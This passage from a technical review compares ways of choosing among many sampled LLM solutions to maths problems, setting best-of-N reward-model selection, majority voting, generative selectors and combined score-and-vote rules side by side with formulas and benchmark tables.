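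A judge can count how often each answer appears when it sees 16 solutions at once, but not when it sees only two. Toshniwal and colleagues ran the GenSelect tournament on the same 64 solutions with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and accuracy was 72.1%, 72.6%, 72.3% and 72.1%, respectively. The selectors' advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from counting votes within the prompt. Common answers do have more entries in the tournament, but they also have more entries in best-of-N. For generative selectors, comparing the reasoning seems to matter more than the count, whereas the evidence from Kim and colleagues' verifier points mainly to the count.

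### Seeing the other solutions is not enough

A judge that sees every solution still has to recognise the right one. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, tested this by using Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, both to generate solutions and to select among them. They then trained the selector by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it chose a correct solution from a group in which at most half were correct. The table gives accuracies in percent with eight solutions per problem.

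| Test | One attempt | Majority vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.4 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 53.3 |

The untrained selector read all eight solutions but did hardly better than a single attempt, and it trailed the vote by 14 points on both years of the AIME. After training, it matched or slightly beat the vote there and beat it by a wide margin on HMMT, where voting brought no gain. The trained selector also beat the vote on solutions by models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although it had been trained only on solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is some evidence that distribution mismatch does not have a strong effect, at least for selectors and for solvers from one model family.

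Kim and colleagues likewise tried GenSelect with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had written their solutions. With 16 solutions, GenSelect scored 1.5 to 10.6 points below their joint verifier across the five benchmarks, and close to the vote on most of them. It also scored below the probe on all five, even though the probe scores each solution separately and GenSelect's language model takes all of them as input. GenSelect took about 130 seconds per group of solutions, and the joint verifier took 0.006 seconds.

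Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured how well untrained models choose among their own samples. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes each wrote eight solutions to each of 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The same model then acted as judge, reading all eight solutions and picking the one it considered most likely to be correct. The table compares the judge's choice with a vote among the same eight solutions. The last column gives the judge's share of the questions that only one of the two got right.

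| Model and test | Judge, % | Vote, % | Questions where they differ | Judge right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 | 9.5 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 | 21.4 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 | 3.6 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 20.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 | 33.3 |

The vote was ahead in all six cases, though for the 7B model the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger judge agreed with the majority more often. When it chose against the majority, it was still usually wrong. The smallest model also had a strong position bias, picking the first solution about three quarters of the time, which extra information could not correct. Guan and Du guard against this by showing each pair in both orders and choosing at random if the judge's preferred solution changes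 with the order.

These comparisons leave out the compute used for judging. When Mirzaei gave majority voting as many generated tokens as the judge had used, the judge trailed by 5 to 14 points at the two smaller sizes and by about 2.5 at 7B. The 7B result is less certain, because the judge led by 2.7 points on the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method had produced a readable answer.

With a stronger judge, selection can beat a vote that uses the same number of generations. Toshniwal and colleagues compared a vote among 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N rounds of GenSelect. With QwQ-32B, selection was ahead by 3.1 points at N = 4 and 3.9 at N = 16. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, selection was 0.4 points behind at N = 4 and 2.7 ahead at N = 16. Both are reasoning models with far more parameters than Mirzaei's, and they write long analyses before choosing.

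It is uncertain whether generative selectors keep their lead over majority voting at large N. Moshkov and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model as both solver and selector, and found that selection became unstable beyond 32 solutions, when the pool no longer fitted into one prompt. The largest gains came with fewer solutions. To handle 64 solutions, the selector made 64 choices, each from a random set of 16, and then took a majority vote among those choices. Selectors of four sizes tested this way beat majority voting on the original solutions by 1.5 to 2.6 points on 196 HMMT problems, and by at most one problem on each year's AIME. The lead was clearer on 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the 32-billion-parameter selector scored 15.7% and majority voting 12.5%.

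## What happens when scores and votes are combined

Joint verifiers and generative selectors both need a new model. A simpler way to use agreement is to keep the reward model's scores and change only the rule for choosing an answer. This also tests the explanations. If best-of-N loses to majority voting, but pooling the same scores by answer beats majority voting, then the scores held useful information that best-of-N discarded by using only the maximum.

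### Weighted voting

Weighted voting groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r(x,s_i).$$

If all scores are equal and positive, the combined rule is ordinary majority voting. With two samples and positive scores, it is the same as best-of-N, because two different answers have one score each. The combined rule and best-of-N can choose different answers only when there are three or more samples.

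As N grows, an answer's total score divided by N approaches $p_a\bar r_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of the solver's solutions that end in answer $a$ and $\bar r_a$ is their mean score. In the limit, weighted voting therefore returns the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean score. Suppose 35% of solutions end in the correct answer and 45% in one wrong answer. Majority voting then returns the wrong answer. Weighted voting returns the correct one only if its mean score is more than 0.45/0.35 ≈ 1.29 times the wrong answer's. If the wrong solutions average 0.50, the correct ones have to average more than about 0.64.

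Such a ratio makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero, which pairwise training doesn't provide. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score −0.5 each, and one gives 15 and scores −1. The totals are −1.5 and −1, so 15 wins with fewer votes and a lower score per solution. Negative scores could explain why, in experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues, weighted voting with the reward model GRM did much worse than the plain vote on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Weighted voting scored 36%, 50% and 55% for the three solvers, while the plain vote scored between 76% and 79%. With another reward model, ArmoRM, weighted voting beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of solver and benchmark.

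Di and colleagues prove that weighted voting can fail even when every score is exact. In their example, the solver gives several responses with a true quality of 0.5 so often that their frequency outweighs their lower quality. This can't happen if exact scores are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, because the wrong answers' totals stay at zero, so on maths problems the danger comes from inexact scores.

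### Pessimistic verification

Pessimistic verification compares mean scores instead of totals, and subtracts a penalty that is largest for rare answers. Montgomery and colleagues adopted the rule from work on Heimdall, a generative verifier. If $n_a$ solutions end in answer $a$, the rule returns

$$\hat a_{\text{pess}}=\arg\max_a\left(\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r(x,s_i)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}\right).$$

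With $\alpha=0$, the answer with the highest mean score wins. With a very large $\alpha$, the penalty outweighs the scores and the rule becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.5$ because it worked best on a separate validation set. The Heimdall experiments had used 0.1, and a stronger verifier probably needs a smaller penalty.

At N = 32 and $\alpha=0.5$, the penalty is 0.87 points for an answer that occurs once and 0.10 for an answer that occurs 16 times. At N = 128, the penalty for a single occurrence rises to 1.21. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer that occurs once with a perfect score at this N loses to any answer with at least 11 votes, even one with a mean score of zero.

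As N grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero for every answer with a fixed share of the solutions, because the answer's vote count grows in proportion to N while $\ln N$ grows slowly. At very large N, the correct answer with a 35% share therefore beats the wrong one with 45% if its mean score is even slightly higher. A wrong answer with a 2% share can also win if it has the highest mean score.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

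Rakhsha and colleagues designed Majority-of-the-Bests to find the answer that best-of-N would return most often if someone could repeat it with fresh solutions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a subset size $m$ smaller than N.
2. Draw $m$ solutions at random from the pool, with replacement, and note the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Return the answer that came up most often.

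A formula can replace the simulation. Sort the solutions by score from lowest to highest, and assume there are no ties. The $k$-th solution wins a subset when all $m$ draws come from the lowest $k$ solutions but not all from the lowest $k-1$, so its share of the wins is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m .$$

Adding these shares for each answer gives the result. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't need a zero point. Rakhsha and colleagues set $m$ either to $\sqrt N$ or by an automatic procedure that searches for a size at which the shares barely change between consecutive candidate sizes. Both worked about equally well.

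Majority-of-the-Bests can be more accurate than both best-of-N and majority voting. Suppose the solver gets a true-or-false question right 40% of the time, and the answers are scored by the earlier reward model, whose noise halves in density every 0.7 points. Best-of-N accuracy levels off at 64%. Majority voting tends to 0%, since the wrong answer gets 60% of the votes. Majority-of-the-Bests tends to 100%, because an answer that wins 64% of the subsets wins the final count. However, if the solver were right only 20% of the time, best-of-N would level off at 40% and Majority-of-the-Bests would tend to 0%.

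The three-level example, in which three quarters of the rare high-scored solutions are wrong, shows why the subset size $m$ has to stay small. The correct answer wins 69% of subsets of 8, so with a large pool the rule returns it almost every time. It wins only 32% of subsets of 128. That can still be the largest share, because many different wrong answers split the other wins, but it keeps falling towards the best-of-N limit of 25% as $m$ grows. If wrong solutions have the same distribution of scores whatever their answer, the share of the most common wrong answer approaches 31% and overtakes that of the correct answer when $m$ is about 157. If all the high-scored wrong solutions gave that one answer, it would overtake the correct answer when $m$ is about 56.

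A pool of 128 solutions contains about two high-scoring ones on average. Even if it contained six, all of them wrong, they would determine the winner in only 32% of the subsets of 8, and the correct answer would still win in about half of all subsets. Ordinary best-of-N would fail on such a pool.

### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues propose Best-of-Majority, which uses the vote as a filter. The method discards every answer whose share of the solutions is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In the experiments, an answer's score is the mean score of all its solutions.

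The rule comes with a guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that the solver gives the correct answer, $\varepsilon$ the root-mean-square error of the scores, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ the error in the correct answer's own score. With the threshold at three quarters of $p$, the expected loss of quality compared with the correct answer is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}+\frac{5}{p}\,e^{-pN/32}.$$

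Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. Huang and colleagues showed that the corresponding worst-case loss for best-of-N grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

The filter makes this difference by removing rare answers. With enough samples, any answer that passes it has a probability of at least $p/4$. An answer this common contributes enough to the average squared error that its score can be off by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. For $p$ = 10% and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this limit is 0.06 at any N, whereas the score of an answer that the solver gives once in 10,000 attempts could be off by a full point. When answers are simply right or wrong, no wrong answer that passes the filter can outscore the correct one if $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt p/3$.

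Di and colleagues call the rule scaling-monotonic. This means that if the reward model is accurate enough and N is large enough, the loss stays below any chosen level, however many more samples the user draws. An individual extra sample may still not help, and the guarantee can require many samples. At $p$ = 10%, the last term falls below 0.05 only after about 2,200 samples. The right threshold also depends on $p$, which the user doesn't know. A correct answer that falls below the threshold cannot win.

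### The eight solutions again

The table applies all the rules to the eight made-up solutions from the first example. The correct answer is 12 with scores A and 15 with scores B. Each row gives the quantity that the rule compares, and the answer with the largest value wins. Majority-of-the-Bests uses subsets of two, and Best-of-Majority uses a threshold of 25%.

| Rule | A: 12 | A: 15 | A: 20 | B: 12 | B: 15 | B: 20 |
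|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Weighted voting | 3.16 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.78 | 2.63 | 0.15 |
| Pessimistic verification | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 62.5% | 14.1% | 23.4% | 37.5% | 60.9% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-Majority | 0.79 | 0.34 | removed | 0.45 | 0.88 | removed |

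Only the four combined rules are right both times. But with subsets of eight instead of two, Majority-of-the-Bests would return 20 for scores A, because the top-scored solution would be selected from 66% of the subsets.

### Scores that lost to the vote and then beat it

Montgomery and colleagues applied two of these rules to the same solutions and scores for which best-of-N had been less accurate than majority voting. The table gives accuracies in percent at N = 32.

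| Test | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Pessimistic verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

Both combined rules beat best-of-N and majority voting on every test. Pessimistic verification gained 1.7 to 8.3 points over best-of-N but only 0.8 to 2.5 over majority voting, and on the AIME, 2.5 points is less than one problem. The lead over majority voting is more believable because it recurred. On AIME 2024, the combined rules stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead as the number of samples rose from 2 to 128, and they also led with all four sizes of solver.

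Scoring 32 solutions added only 2% to the computation and took 1.7 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes to write them. Using that extra computation to generate more solutions would have added less than one to the vote.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared their small verifier with Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters and also used pessimistic verification. When Heimdall wrote one critique per solution, the small verifier with a combined rule was more accurate for the same computation at every N up to 128. With two critiques per solution, Heimdall became more accurate once the budget slightly exceeded the computation needed to write 32 solutions. At smaller budgets, the critiques used up much of the computation, which left Heimdall too few solutions to choose from.

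Rakhsha and colleagues tested Majority-of-the-Bests on more problems, using 30 combinations of benchmark, solver and reward model at N = 128. They report improvements over best-of-N in 25 of them. That count seems to include ties, because their detailed results for the automatic subset size show 23 gains, two ties and five losses. Each loss was smaller than one point. Majority-of-the-Bests beat majority voting in all 30 combinations. With the newer Skywork reward model, it beat majority voting in 15 more set-ups and best-of-N in 14 of those.

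MATH500 is the most useful benchmark here, since best-of-N usually lost to the vote there. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Solver and reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 60.7 | 51.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 60.7 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork | 60.7 | 54.5 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
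| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 66.4 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 66.4 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Skywork | 66.4 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.9 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 52.9 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Skywork | 52.9 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 |

Both combined rules beat majority voting in all nine rows. With the Llama solver and ArmoRM's scores, best-of-N did 9 points worse than majority voting, while both combined rules did 2 points better. The nine rows aren't independent, since they share 500 problems and three sets of solutions, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

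Di and colleagues tried Best-of-Majority with thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5%. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, across those thresholds.

| Test | N | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 86.0–87.4 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 85.3–86.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 500 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 50.0–56.7 |

The filter helped at every threshold on MATH-500 and GSM8K, although on MATH-500 it beat the vote by at most one point. On the AIME, it solved at most one problem more or fewer than best-of-N, and the threshold that did best on MATH-500 was one of the two worst there. As N rose to 2,000 on the AIME, Best-of-Majority stayed roughly steady while best-of-N tended to decline, as the theory predicts.

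The vote's score of 36.7% on the AIME is suspiciously low, about half what Giannone and colleagues measured for a vote among 32 solutions by the same solver. Something in the set-up, perhaps a tight length limit, probably lowered the solver's accuracy, so the rule's lead over the vote there is weak evidence that the rule is better.

### A correct solution outvoted

Combining scores with votes can also lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues applied weighted voting to scorers that had beaten majority voting when used alone. The table gives accuracies in percent at N = 64.

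| Test | Majority vote | Process reward model | The same, weighted | Probe | The same, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| AMC12 | 44.0 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| AIME | 35.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 47.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 27.9 | 33.9 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.1 |

Weighted voting lowered the process reward model's accuracy on all five benchmarks, though it was still more accurate than the plain majority vote on each. On the AIME, the drop grew from 1.7 points with 4 samples to 6.6 with 16 and 8.0 with 64. Weighted voting improved the probe's accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on the two where the solver was right least often.

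Kim and colleagues give an example from Omni-MATH in which only one of 16 solutions was correct. The probe gave it the highest score, so best-of-N would have returned it, but weighted voting ranked it lower because its answer had only one vote. If a correct solution scores 0.9 and five wrong solutions share an answer and score 0.2 each, the wrong answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9. To beat five wrong solutions that share an answer, a single correct solution must score more than five times their average.

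The other combined rules also put a solution at a disadvantage when no other sample shares its answer. Pessimistic verification gives such solutions the largest penalty, and Best-of-Majority may remove them before using the scores. In Majority-of-the-Bests with N = 64 and subsets of 8, the top-scored solution is selected from only 12% of the subsets. Rakhsha and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty and found that using smaller subsets instead of all N solutions hurt performance most where the scorer was accurate but the solver was usually wrong.

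Inaccurate score sizes may add to the process reward model's losses, because weighted voting depends on the relative sizes of the scores, while best-of-N depends only on their order. The model's scores differed from the actual share of correct solutions by an average of 18 points on MATH and 22 on Omni-MATH, compared with 7 and 12 for the probe. If wrong solutions score too high, a few with the same answer can together outweigh a correct solution that the model ranks first. A steeper weighting, such as the square of each score, would make weighted voting behave more like best-of-N and might recover some of the loss.

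Weighted voting also helped the scorer that had fallen behind majority voting. It raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' one-layer verifier from 46.3% to 52.1% on OlympiadBench and from 72.5% to 74.4% on MATH, putting it ahead of majority voting on both. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the solver, the verifier's accuracy on MATH rose from 16.7% to 29.5%.

### What the combined rules imply about the cause

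These results are good evidence that taking the maximum score wastes information. In Best-of-Majority's test on MATH-500 with 500 samples, a threshold of 0.3% removed only answers that occurred once, yet it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%, nearly two thirds of the largest gain from any threshold. This suggests that extreme scores on such answers caused much of the lost accuracy, at least in Di and colleagues' version of best-of-N, which favours them. For Kim and colleagues' process reward model, however, the highest scores were a better guide than the totals.

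Distribution mismatch can't have made the scores worthless, because Rakhsha and colleagues used public reward models without retraining them for the solvers, and pooling the scores still improved on majority voting. But a mismatch that spoiled only a few of the highest scores would produce the same result, since pooling would hide those errors too. Pooling also helped Montgomery and colleagues, whose verifier was trained on their solvers' own output, so the gain doesn't depend on a mismatch.

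The gains also fit the idea that a reward model lacks the vote count because it scores each solution separately. Every combined rule adds that count but also weakens the influence of extreme scores, so a win over best-of-N doesn't show which change caused the gain. The process reward model's losses show that adding the count doesn't always help. A simple sum may give the count too much weight, which would explain why Kim and colleagues' trained joint verifier did better than weighted voting.

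A cleaner test would reduce the effect of extreme scores without adding a vote. For each problem, an experimenter could give the top 5% of solutions the same score and pick one of them at random. If this rule kept pace with majority voting as N grew, extreme scores would be the main cause of the reward model's shortfall. If it levelled off below majority voting, while weighted voting with the same capped scores stayed ahead, the main cause would be that the rule ignores how many solutions share an answer. Iyengar ran a similar comparison on software issues, between the highest score and fixed cut-offs, but it stopped at 16 attempts, and patches have no short final answer to vote on.
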